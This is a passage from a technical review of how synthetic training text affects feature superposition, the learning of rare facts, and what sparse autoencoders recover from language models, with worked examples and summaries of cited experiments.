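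0.05 × (¼ + ¼) = 0.025

If the network has room for only one direction, it should keep the merged one, which captures 95 percent of the variation in the pair. If it has a spare dimension, it should represent the two features separately. If other features need the same space, the outcome depends on how much error dropping each one would add. Dropping an independent feature that is either 0 or 1 and fires with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the mean squared error, because the best constant guess is p. Losing the distinction between tone and list therefore adds about as much error as dropping a feature that fires on 2.6 percent of inputs. Most features in a language model are probably much rarer, so the model would benefit from storing the distinction, provided that it helps predict later tokens.

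Merging is more likely for rare pairs. If a pair occurs in one input in 10,000 and separates in 5 percent of those cases, distinguishing its two features is worth only as much as representing a feature that fires 2.5 times in a million inputs.

Human text in the training mixture also helps keep features apart. If the tone and list features occur separately in 10 percent of human inputs but never in generated ones, they occur separately in 5 percent of a half-and-half mixture, as in this example. So complete merging is mainly a risk for models trained only on templated text, or for pairs of features that rarely occur separately in human text either.

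### Detecting merged directions

The capacity measure from Scherlis and colleagues gives ½ to each feature in both a merged pair and an antipodal pair, because it squares the overlaps and so ignores their signs. It therefore cannot distinguish merged features, which reinforce each other, from antipodal features, which cancel.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, offer a way to measure how whole groups of features share space. They compute

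F = WWᵀ = Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ

and divide the activation space into the eigenspaces of F, which are perpendicular subspaces that F stretches by different amounts. They then record how much of each feature's squared length lies in each eigenspace. Parts of features in different eigenspaces do not interfere. If templates tie a group of features together, the group should occupy fewer dimensions than it does in a model trained on more varied text. Reversing the direction of any feature leaves F unchanged, so a researcher would still need the signs of the overlaps to identify merging.

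Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each. They varied width and sparsity but not the correlations between features, so they did not test this prediction. Applying the method to a language model would also require knowing the model's feature directions, which researchers can only estimate.

### Rewriting that breaks accidental links

Generated text can also weaken correlations. Suppose the only human-written source on a drug in a corpus is a formal clinical guideline. Facts about the drug then always appear in formal medical prose. If a generator rewrites the guideline and other sources in several styles, the style no longer predicts the content.

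*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes a corpus of this kind, built from 178 clinical guidelines. Four models each rewrote all the guidelines as paraphrases and encyclopedia-style articles, and half of them also as questions and answers. The corpus has 17,800 documents, including 120 versions of each guideline that was rewritten in all three formats. Because every model wrote in every format, a model's habits were not confined to one format. Some habits may still appear throughout the corpus, since "testament to" was common in instruction-tuned models from different companies.

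Varied phrasing in training text can change what a model's activations contain. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment with artificial biographies that used probes to test how early in a biography the activations revealed facts about the person. With one biography per person, probes for the employer's name were only 2 percent accurate until the token just before the name, where accuracy jumped to 100 percent. With several reworded and reordered versions, probes for all six facts were nearly 100 percent accurate before the text had mentioned any of them. The single fixed text probably let the model link the employer to the words that came before it. Once those words varied, only the person's name predicted the employer reliably, so the model linked the employer to the person's name.

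## Rare facts: lost, memorised or repeated

Facts about little-known people, places and things make up much of what generated text leaves out. Toy networks store or drop each feature separately, but a fact links several features, so a model can represent every feature involved without storing the fact. Whether it stores the fact then depends on how often the training text states the link.

### A fact as a link between features

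In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value. One fact about an invented chemist, Edith Marlow, might be (Edith Marlow, birthplace, Whitby). A model can learn what a birthplace is from texts about millions of other people, and it can learn about Whitby from travel guides. But it can learn that Marlow was born there only from texts about her.

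*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on how models recall such a fact. An early attention layer, which moves information between tokens, combines the parts of the person's name at the name's last token. Later layers use this combination to look up the stored information about the person. A final attention layer then selects the attribute needed to continue the sentence. The lookup is specific to one person, whereas the features for attributes and values are shared across everyone in the training text.

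The model stores the lookup in its weights, so Marlow takes up no room in an activation vector until a text mentions her. A model's width therefore limits how many facts it can store, but less directly than the critical width formula might suggest. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, this capacity depended on the model's total parameter count and hardly at all on whether it was wide or deep.

### When a network stores examples instead of features

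A model can also memorise a passage about Marlow as a whole, without separating the facts in it. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied this using the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. They trained it on a fixed set of T inputs, which it went over 50,000 times, instead of drawing new inputs at every step. Each of the 10,000 features was active on one input in 1,000, so a typical input had about ten active features. The network had only two dimensions, and every input vector had the same length.

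When the number of training examples, T, was small, the feature directions had no clear pattern, but the activations for the training inputs lay at the corners of a regular polygon with T corners. The network represented each example, rather than each feature, with its own direction. Two inputs with ten active features each, out of 10,000, share a feature only about 1 percent of the time, and two inputs never occur at once, so a negative bias can filter out the interference between them.

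When T reached several thousand, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, the arrangement was messy and the error on new inputs was higher than in either regime. The switch to general features came at about 5,000 inputs in the original experiment and 20,000 in a replication by Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers found the reason for the difference.

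Jermyn then varied how often the features fired. General features appeared when each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training set, and changing the weight decay did not change this threshold. One plausible reason is that a feature seen only once appears with a single set of nine other features, so its part of the input can't be identified from the data. Further examples that pair it with different features make it possible to separate them. The pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions, so ten is not a general threshold.

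In another test, Jermyn repeated one input within a set of 30,000. Two or three copies changed nothing, but with five, the network gave that input its own direction in place of one of the five general features. At the usual frequency, each general feature would have occurred about 30 times in that set. Five copies were still enough, probably because storing the input removes the error on all its active features at once.

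A synthetic corpus can contain many tokens but few underlying examples. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes a corpus of 1,764 paraphrases made from 36 documents. The paraphrases contain 10.9 million tokens, about 52 times as many as the originals. Such text gives a model many different examples of grammar and style, but only 36 combinations of content. By analogy with the toy results, a model might learn general features for the wording and memorise the content of each document as a block. This is conjecture, because toy inputs have no counterpart to the difference between wording and content, and few language models train on the same text anywhere near 50,000 times.

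### How many exposures a fact needs

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, in any wording. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. The models stored up to about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. If Marlow's birthplace is one of 200 equally likely towns, storing it takes 7.6 bits, or about four parameters at the higher rate.

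Estimates of total capacity vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher rate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but it also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes. When a model fails to learn a single rare fact, it is usually because the model saw the fact too few times rather than because it had too few parameters.

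Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured this in more natural conditions. They mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web text, with the biographies making up 7 percent of a billion tokens. They split the people into nine equal groups, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 biographies per person. A model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20 to 80 percent between about 10 and 100 exposures.

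Lu and Zhang also trained the same model with coarser, 4-bit arithmetic. Its loss on web text rose by only 2 percent, but it needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to recall the same share of facts. Average loss may not reveal that rare facts have been lost, because it gives them very little weight. In their data, the six rarest groups held two-thirds of the people but only 12 percent of the biographies.

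The number of exposures needed to learn a fact depends on the model and the test. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters answered multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Larger models may need fewer, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites evidence that 7-billion-parameter models acquire facts more effectively than 1-billion-parameter ones. Counting exposures in a real corpus is harder than counting names, because a text can mention Marlow without saying where she was born.

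If a model must see a fact dozens of times to learn it, a narrower corpus can teach more facts than a broad one of the same size. The invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models* average 73 tokens, so a billion tokens hold about 13.7 million of them. If each biography described a different person, a small model would learn almost nothing about any of them. With 100 biographies for each of 137,000 people, the model would learn many of their facts, though the corpus would cover 99 percent fewer people. The theory of critical width leaves out this effect because it assumes unlimited data.

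### How common and rare facts affect each other

Facts that are too rare to learn can also slow the learning of other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as many tokens of "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. The pool was so large that the model had little chance to learn about any of them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did not reduce the useful knowledge stored.

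This differs from the toy networks, where dropping a feature leaves the best arrangement of the others unchanged. The toy result describes the end point of training, and junk seems to slow progress towards it. After 1,000 exposures, the model trained with junk stored only 1.3 times less than a model trained without junk had stored after 100. Removing facts that appear only once might therefore help a model learn moderately rare ones. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because its useful and useless biographies looked alike. Adding a marker to the useful ones, such as the domain name of a trusted website, cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold.

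Common facts can more directly help a model learn rare ones, because the model learns from them how to look facts up. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies and found that it learned in three phases. The model first learned which values were common overall, such as the most frequent birthplaces. It then made almost no progress for a long time before learning facts about individuals. During this plateau, it developed the attention patterns that connect an attribute to the right name. When the researchers gave a new model these patterns from the start, the plateau disappeared.

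The plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about, and it was shorter when some people appeared far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues set the frequencies with the same kind of power law as Guo and colleagues, and the plateau was shortest for exponents between 0.6 and 0.8. After the plateau, uneven frequencies slowed learning, because the model had few chances to learn about the rarest people. The most effective schedule began with a small group and then included everyone equally often. If this holds for real corpora, narrow text would help most early in training and be most harmful later.

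*Physics of Language Models* had earlier found a similar benefit. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, with one biography per person. When they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on questions about the first group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although that group's biographies had not changed. Replacing the celebrity biographies with general text did not have this effect, so the common examples probably have to resemble the rare ones.

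### Rewriting facts in varied forms

Repeating the same text is a poor way to expose a model to a fact more often. In the same experiments, a model with 124 million parameters was trained 540 times on one fixed biography of each person and could recite it almost perfectly. After Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half the people, it correctly answered only 9.7 percent of questions about the other half. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy was 96.6 percent.

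Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. Five versions with new wording but a fixed order gave 41 percent, while five shuffled versions of the same six sentences gave 70 percent. A generator that paraphrases a page sentence by sentence keeps the original order, so it may miss much of the benefit.

Varied versions of a fact take up little extra capacity. In the later experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write each biography 40 times and trained on these versions for 25 passes, giving 1,000 exposures to each biography. The trained models stored almost as many bits per parameter as before. The small loss came from irrelevant details the generator added.

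Rewriting can help only with facts that the new text keeps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, compared ways of rewriting Wikipedia and checked which facts from the articles reached the new corpus. WRAP, which rewrites each passage in four styles, covered 82 percent of the facts in articles with fewer than 20 facts, but only 61 percent in articles with 100 or more. The rewrites often left out people mentioned in passing, rows of tables and exact dates. Because the same generator writes every version, adding more versions won't necessarily recover a fact that it tends to leave out.

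Wang and colleagues instead extracted individual facts first and then asked the generator to write about each one. This raised coverage of the longest articles to 82.5 percent. They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of each corpus. Its accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes little-known subjects, rose from 23.1 percent to 25.7 percent with WRAP and to 29.8 percent with their method. Better coverage probably explains part of the difference, but their method also varied the formats and repeated the chosen facts. Even the model trained with their method scored only 5.6 percent on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions.

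### One chemist in five corpora

Suppose 30 documents in a human corpus mention Edith Marlow, and 12 of them say she was born in Whitby. The table shows what happens to this fact in five corpora of equal size. The last column assumes that a small model's recall rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures, from 20 percent at 10 exposures to 80 percent at 100, roughly as Lu and Zhang found.

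| Training text | Documents that name her | Documents that give her birthplace | Chance that the model learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human corpus | 30 | 12 | About 25 percent |
| Text a model writes from memory, without Marlow | 0 | 0 | None |
| Half of each of these | 15 | 6 | Small |
| Synthetic corpus with one page about her | 1 | 1 | Close to none |
| The same, with that page rewritten 100 times | 100 | 60 | About 67 percent |

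When Marlow is absent from the training text, no feature specific to her can form, although the model may still have features for chemists, birthplaces and Whitby. It may also answer questions about her confidently. Zucchet and colleagues found that models began to give overconfident answers about unseen people at the same time as they learned facts about the people in their training text. Adding facts about her later is difficult too. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

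She still appears in the half-and-half mixture, but six exposures are too few for a small model to learn most facts. Mixing in generated text can therefore make a fact too rare for the model to learn, even though every fact is still in the corpus.

A model will usually learn nothing it can use from seeing a page once. If training repeats that page hundreds of times, the model may memorise it, as the toy network stores an example. It could then complete the sentence "Edith Marlow was born in" without being able to answer a question about her birthplace.

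Rewriting makes the fact common enough for the model to store. If the versions vary in order as well as wording, the model also links the fact to her name. The table assumes that 60 of the 100 versions keep her birthplace, but the number could be close to zero if the generator leaves it out as a minor detail. If the generator mistakenly writes "Whitney" each time, the model will learn the mistake just as well.

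### Encyclopedias as seeds

The last case is the basis for an argument that synthetic corpora can teach rare facts better than web text. Web text covers subjects very unevenly. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in an open model's training text, and even among these, a few names appeared far more often than most. An encyclopedia gives a minor subject its own article, and rewriting can turn that article into dozens of exposures. The PopQA gains support the argument, although they don't show how the same model would have done if trained on the original articles.

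SYNTH takes the idea furthest, since its makers train models on nothing else. According to the announcement, *SYNTH* (2025), the corpus grew mainly out of 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteers chose as vital to any encyclopedia. One model trained on just under 200 billion tokens of it, or up to 4 million tokens per article. Its makers report that this model scored higher on benchmarks than other models of its size while training on 10 to 50 times less data.

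The choice of seed articles limits which rare facts synthetic text can cover. Wang and colleagues started from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, and SYNTH's core is less than 1 percent as large. If Marlow has a short Wikipedia article, facts about her could benefit from Wang and colleagues' method but would almost certainly be missing from SYNTH. If she appears only in local newspapers and a university archive, both leave her out, and web text is the only one of the three sources that might mention her. SYNTH's makers added material on specialised subjects such as chemistry and law, but they tested memorisation with questions drawn from their Wikipedia set, so the test cannot measure what the seeds leave out.

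## Which features a sparse autoencoder recovers

A model can store a rare feature that researchers fail to find. They usually search with an SAE, whose latents depend on both the model and the text they run through it. So if an SAE trained on narrower text has fewer or stranger latents, the model itself may be no different.

### Three corpora and four SAEs

Three bodies of text affect which features researchers find with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The model's training text determines which features the model stores. The SAE learns its latents from the model's activations on the SAE's training text. Researchers then use evaluation text to count active latents, label them and score the reconstruction.

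To separate these effects, an experiment on synthetic text needs at least two models and four SAEs:

| | SAE trained on human text | SAE trained on synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| **Model trained on human text** | A | B |
| **Model trained on synthetic text** | C | D |

The two models should have the same architecture and training procedure, and the four SAEs should have the same size, sparsity and number of training tokens. All four also need the same evaluation text, which has to contain the rare features.

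The SAEs in A and C learned from the same human text, so the difference between A and C comes from the model's training text. A and B use the same model, so the difference between them comes from the SAE's training text. A and D differ in both, so comparing them cannot show which one mattered.

Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 rare concepts in two models, one trained on human text and one on synthetic text. (The numbers here are invented.) In the human-text model, an SAE trained on human text has latents for 600 of the concepts, and an SAE trained on synthetic text has latents for 250. In the synthetic-text model, the counts are 500 and 200. Changing both the model and the SAE's training text from human to synthetic loses 400 concepts, but changing only the model loses 100 with human SAE text and 50 with synthetic SAE text. Most of the fall therefore comes from the SAE's training text, and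 the synthetic-text model may still represent many of the missing concepts.

The evaluation text should cover several domains, since the same property can look different in each. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of datasets to study a model's ability to recognise answerable questions.

### How often a feature must fire

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so features compete for them. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on a fraction p of tokens, and no existing latent covers its direction. If the SAE pays a penalty of λ per unit of activity, the best activity for a new latent is 1 − λ/2, and adding the latent lowers the average loss by

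p (1 − λ/2)²

This is positive however rare the feature is, so giving it an unused latent always helps. But the latent may be worth more if it represents something else. With λ = 0.2, a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens is worth about 0.00000008. A finer detail of a common feature, if it fires on 1 percent of tokens and capturing it reduces the squared error by only 0.001 each time, is worth 0.00001, over 100 times as much.

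In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents learned to reconstruct points on a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into more and shorter arcs, which reduced the loss slightly. An SAE could likewise use many latents on the circle that represents the months in a language model, and none on rarer features.

#### Frequency and dictionary size

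The best-known measurement of the frequency limit comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues picked 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated how often each concept's name occurred in text like the SAE's training data. They then checked which concepts had a latent in each of their three SAEs. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had one, but rarely mentioned elements did not.

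A concept had a 50% chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). The three SAEs had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents, so the thresholds were slightly below one occurrence in that many tokens. If this pattern holds for larger SAEs, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents to have the same chance.

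The model could list all of London's boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of them. The reconstruction can still contain information that has no dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears 100 times in a billion tokens of SAE training text. This frequency is just high enough to give it an even chance of getting a latent in the largest of these SAEs. If the concept becomes ten times rarer in the training text, it appears only 10 times, and an SAE would need about 100 million live latents to give it an even chance. Training on 10 billion tokens would bring the count back to 100, but the concept would still be ten times rarer relative to the features competing with it.

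Even if the autoencoder learned a working latent for the rarer concept, that latent would usually count as dead because the concept would not appear in the sample. By the earlier formula for finite samples, a sample of 10 million tokens has a 37 percent chance of containing no examples of the original concept and a 90 percent chance of containing no examples of the rarer one.

Templeton and colleagues could not tell which of the two frequencies mattered, because the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's. This gap matters a great deal for synthetic text. Their analysis covers only A in the table.

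*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that SAEs for an image model failed to give a dedicated latent to purple underparts, which few of the birds in its dataset have. This result is consistent with the frequency limit but does not fill the gap, because a single failure does not show how recovery changes with frequency, and the model's and the SAE's data were not varied separately.

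### Text chosen for the SAE

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a preliminary report, compares SAEs trained on web text and on chat data, using the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in such models, which is linked to their refusal of harmful requests. The SAE trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents. Its most relevant latent was too general, and worked less well than the direction itself for steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). The SAE trained on chat data was better for both rebuilding the direction and steering. Because the model was the same, the web-text SAE's failure did not mean that the model lacked the feature.

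The two texts in this comparison differed in subject and format, but not in whether people or models wrote them. The comparison still shows that a narrower corpus can be better for finding a particular feature. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies the same idea to rare concepts by training SAEs for particular domains. If a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens of general text but once in 10,000 tokens of specialist text, a billion tokens would contain 100 examples of it in general text and 100,000 in specialist text. A synthetic corpus that covers a specialist subject thoroughly could have the same benefit.

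A well-matched corpus also avoids latents for material that the model never learned. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) aims to remove the dependence on external datasets. Training an SAE on text that the model writes would do this, but rare features would again be a problem. A model can often recognise a person or place that it would almost never mention unprompted, and an SAE trained only on the model's output would have few chances to learn a latent for that person or place.

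### When features occur together

Repeated phrasing can prevent an SAE from recovering individual features, even if the model stores each one separately. SAE training favours accurate reconstruction with few active latents. When features often occur together, the dictionary that best achieves this may not have one latent per feature.

#### Composed latents

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, studied inputs that each combined one of two colours with one of two shapes, with all four combinations equally common. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of another.

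If red is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1), a red circle produces the activation (1, 1). An SAE with separate latents for red and circle reconstructs it with a total activity of 2. A single latent for "red circle", pointing diagonally, reconstructs it equally well with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Four latents are enough for either scheme, because there are four features and four combinations. The penalty on activity therefore favours latents for combinations, which researchers call composed latents.

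The trained SAEs mostly learned combinations of the true features. In one set of five runs, only one found any true feature on its own. Varying the learning rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty did not reliably help, nor did adding a penalty on latents with overlapping directions.

When Anders and colleagues let features appear alone on 75 percent of inputs, with independent strengths, SAEs found the true features more often but still not reliably. If all strengths are equal, separate latents have lower total activity than composed ones once features appear alone on more than about 59 percent of inputs. The threshold is lower if strengths vary independently. SAEs can therefore learn composed latents even when separate ones would have a smaller penalty.

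This case is unusually favourable to composed latents because it has no more combinations than features. With 30 tones and 30 formats, an SAE would need 900 latents to represent every combination separately, but only 60 to represent every feature. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features in such cases. A templated corpus could make composed latents favourable again. If a generator always uses the same format with a given tone, only 30 combinations occur, and 30 composed latents can reconstruct them all.

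If two features always occur together in the SAE's training text, more training cannot teach the SAE to separate them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate such features without further assumptions. The model may have learned them separately from more varied text, which is one reason to train an SAE on human text even when the model's own training text is synthetic.

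#### Absorption

The earlier example of an S-word latent that does not activate on "short" has a similar explanation. The word "short" always begins with S, so the model's activation contains both the direction for S-words and the direction for "short". If the two directions are perpendicular and have strength 1, representing them with separate latents takes a total activity of 2. If the latent for "short" also includes the S direction, it can represent both alone with an activity of √2. The S-word latent then does not activate on "short", but the reconstruction is just as accurate, so explained variance does not reveal the gap.

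SAEs that keep only the few largest latent activations are trained without a penalty on activity, but they still benefit from absorption because it lets another latent be active in place of the absorbed one.

A hole makes a latent miss more cases when the text repeats the excluded word more often. For example, if "short" accounts for 2 percent of S-words in human text but 10 percent in a generator's text, the share of S-words that the S latent misses because of this hole rises from 2 to 10 percent. Narrower text could also create more holes, because latents that no longer have rare features to represent may come to represent specific words or phrases instead. None of the work described here tests this second prediction by comparing SAEs trained on human and synthetic text.

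#### Hedging

When an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, one latent may have to represent several features. If those features are correlated, the latent tends to mix their directions, which researchers call hedging.

Suppose a model stores "formal tone" and "numbered list" at right angles, but the SAE has only one latent for both. The latent fires whenever the tone is formal. Half of all formal texts contain a list, and no other texts do. If the latent points only along the tone direction, the average squared error on formal texts is 0.5. Adding half of the list direction reduces it to 0.25. The SAE then includes half of the list direction in its reconstruction of every formal text, whether or not the text contains a list.

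If lists were equally common in formal and informal texts, the SAE's constant offset could represent their average, and mixing the directions would bring no benefit. The amount of the list direction in the latent equals the difference between the rates of lists in formal and informal texts. A generator that concentrates lists more in formal texts would therefore increase hedging, even if the total number of lists stayed the same.

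### A test with known features

The true features of a language model are unknown, so nobody can check a sparse autoencoder's latents against them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides toy data with known features that resemble a model's activations more closely than earlier toy data do. The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The most common feature fires on about 40 percent of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000. Roughly two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when "dog" does. The data also include weak random correlations between features.

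Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained the SAEs, which had 4,096 latents, on 200 million inputs. They matched each latent with the true feature closest to it in direction, then used the latent to predict when that feature was active. They scored these predictions with F1, which is high only if the latent fires on most inputs containing the feature and on few others. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

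SAEs that reconstructed their input accurately did not reliably learn accurate latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, explained the most variance but had poor F1 scores. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fit the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance, but their latents matched the true features less well. The SAEs seem to have used accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

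The test most relevant to templated text varied the strength of the random correlations while keeping the number of active latents fixed. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, whose result seems to reflect dead latents. F1 scores fell slightly, and the match between latent and feature directions showed no clear trend. Hedging would produce this pattern, but the effect was small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that superposition and the hierarchy, itself an extreme form of correlation, had larger effects that hid it.

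The benchmark provides much less evidence about rare features. Even its rarest feature fired about 100,000 times during training, compared with 100 times for the concept in the earlier example. The true features are also linear by construction, so any failure comes from the SAE. Real activations may be harder for an SAE to decompose.

### When different SAEs agree

When a model's true features are unknown, researchers can check whether separately trained SAEs find the same latents, but the SAEs often do not. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data learned substantially different latents when only the random seed differed. The seed sets the SAE's initial weights, so a difference between one SAE trained on human text and one trained on synthetic text could be due to chance.

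The disagreement may be less serious than it sounds. By the same account, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and clustered in subspaces that did reappear. Different SAEs may find the same subspaces but divide them into latents differently. If so, comparing subspaces would be more reliable for synthetic text than comparing individual latents.

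The amount of text an SAE is trained on also has a large effect on which features it recovers. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of web text and matched the latents of the smaller runs one-to-one with those of the largest. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of latents had a close match after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already near the level of the largest run after 5 million tokens, so an SAE can reproduce activations well long before its individual latents are stable.

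These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many latents two full-size runs would share if they differed only in seed. Studies of synthetic text need the same baseline. If two SAEs trained on human text with different seeds share 40 percent of their latents, a 38 percent overlap between a human-text SAE and a synthetic-text SAE is no evidence of a difference.

Agreement between SAEs is useful evidence that a latent is real, but not proof. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained pairs of SAEs on toy data with 512 known features. The more closely a latent matched one in the other SAE, the more closely it tended to match a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But in some runs, each SAE also had about 15 rarely active latents that closely matched latents in the other SAE but no true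 feature. Templates could also cause SAEs to share errors by presenting the same misleading combinations to each of them.

#### Conditions for recovery

Theory gives conditions under which an SAE-like method should find the true features. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into three stages. First, the network must represent the underlying features up to a linear transformation, as theory predicts for networks trained to classify. Sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, must then separate those features. Finally, behavioural tests check whether the recovered features correspond to human concepts. Narrow text can interfere with the first stage if the model is trained on it, and with the second if the SAE is.

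For the second stage, the features must be sparse enough. If at most k are active at once, a guarantee of unique recovery requires every set of 2k feature directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, two different sets of k features could produce the same activation. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) derives a classic result of this kind, assuming that features combine linearly and without noise. At most m directions can be linearly independent in m dimensions, so k cannot exceed m/2. Text that activates more features at once brings k closer to this limit.

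The sparsity condition makes the active features identifiable only once their directions are known. To learn the directions, the method also needs data in which the features occur in enough different combinations. A corpus can meet the sparsity condition easily but still lack these combinations, for example when two features always appear together.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the activations will eventually find the same directions as one trained on all of them. The proof assumes that both SAEs have the same objective and draw on the same distribution of activations, and that there is a unique best solution, which training finds. Generating text synthetically changes which activations occur, so a synthetic corpus is not a random fraction of a human one. Even with unlimited synthetic text, an SAE may therefore find different directions from one trained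 on human text.

### Scores that improve on narrow text

Most SAE scores are averages over a corpus, so less diverse evaluation text can raise them without any change to the SAE. Suppose common features account for 90 percent of the variation in activations and rare features for 10 percent. If an SAE reproduces 95 percent of the common part and none of the rare part, its explained variance is 85.5 percent. On text without the rare features, the same SAE's explained variance is 95 percent.

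Explained variance can also fall. If the narrower text instead lacks much of the common variation but keeps the rare part, the same SAE might reproduce 95 percent of 40 units of common variation and none of the 10 rare units, which gives a score of 76 percent. Because the score can rise or fall depending on which variation is lost, it is weak evidence of the latents' quality on its own.

Averages over live latents have a similar problem, because they can rise when fewer latents fire, even if no latent improves. For example, an SAE might have 6,000 latents for common features, which score 0.9 on some test, and 4,000 for rare features, which score 0.6, giving an average of 0.78. If the rare latents never fire on a narrow evaluation corpus and the researcher leaves them out, the average rises to 0.9.

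Low diversity can also hide errors in automatic labels. In automated interpretability, one language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common, and a model then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire. If formal reports and numbered lists always appear together in a corpus, the labels "formal report" and "numbered list" lead to the same predictions. A composed latent, or a latent with the wrong label, can then get a perfect score because the corpus has no passages with only one of the two features to reveal the mistake.

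Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on either a random sample of activations or a sample chosen so that its activations were far apart. The spread-out sample gave better automated interpretability scores in 79 percent of matched comparisons, but the random sample gave better reconstruction. A higher interpretability score therefore need not mean a better SAE overall. The spread-out sample also contained more unusually large activations, so the comparison did not test diversity alone.

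### Untrained models as a control

The strongest reason for caution comes from experiments on untrained models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested the descriptions.

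In many settings, the random models' latents scored about as well as the trained models' latents. The gap was wider for small models than for large ones. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained models random input vectors that changed each time a token appeared, and the descriptions then did little better than chance.

One possible reason SAEs find latents in networks with random weights is that text is already sparse. These networks still give each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a latent for a rare word even if the network has learned nothing about it. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks might add sparse structure of their own, and leave open which explanation is right.

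This is a particular problem for C in the table, the SAE that learns from human text run through a model trained on synthetic text. As in the Wikipedia thought experiment, a latent for a Danish word could come from the SAE's training text alone. The comparison needs a third model, with random weights, and an SAE trained on its activations on the same human text. If that SAE has the same latent, finding the latent in C is not evidence that the synthetic corpus taught the model the word.

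### Measures that are harder to fool

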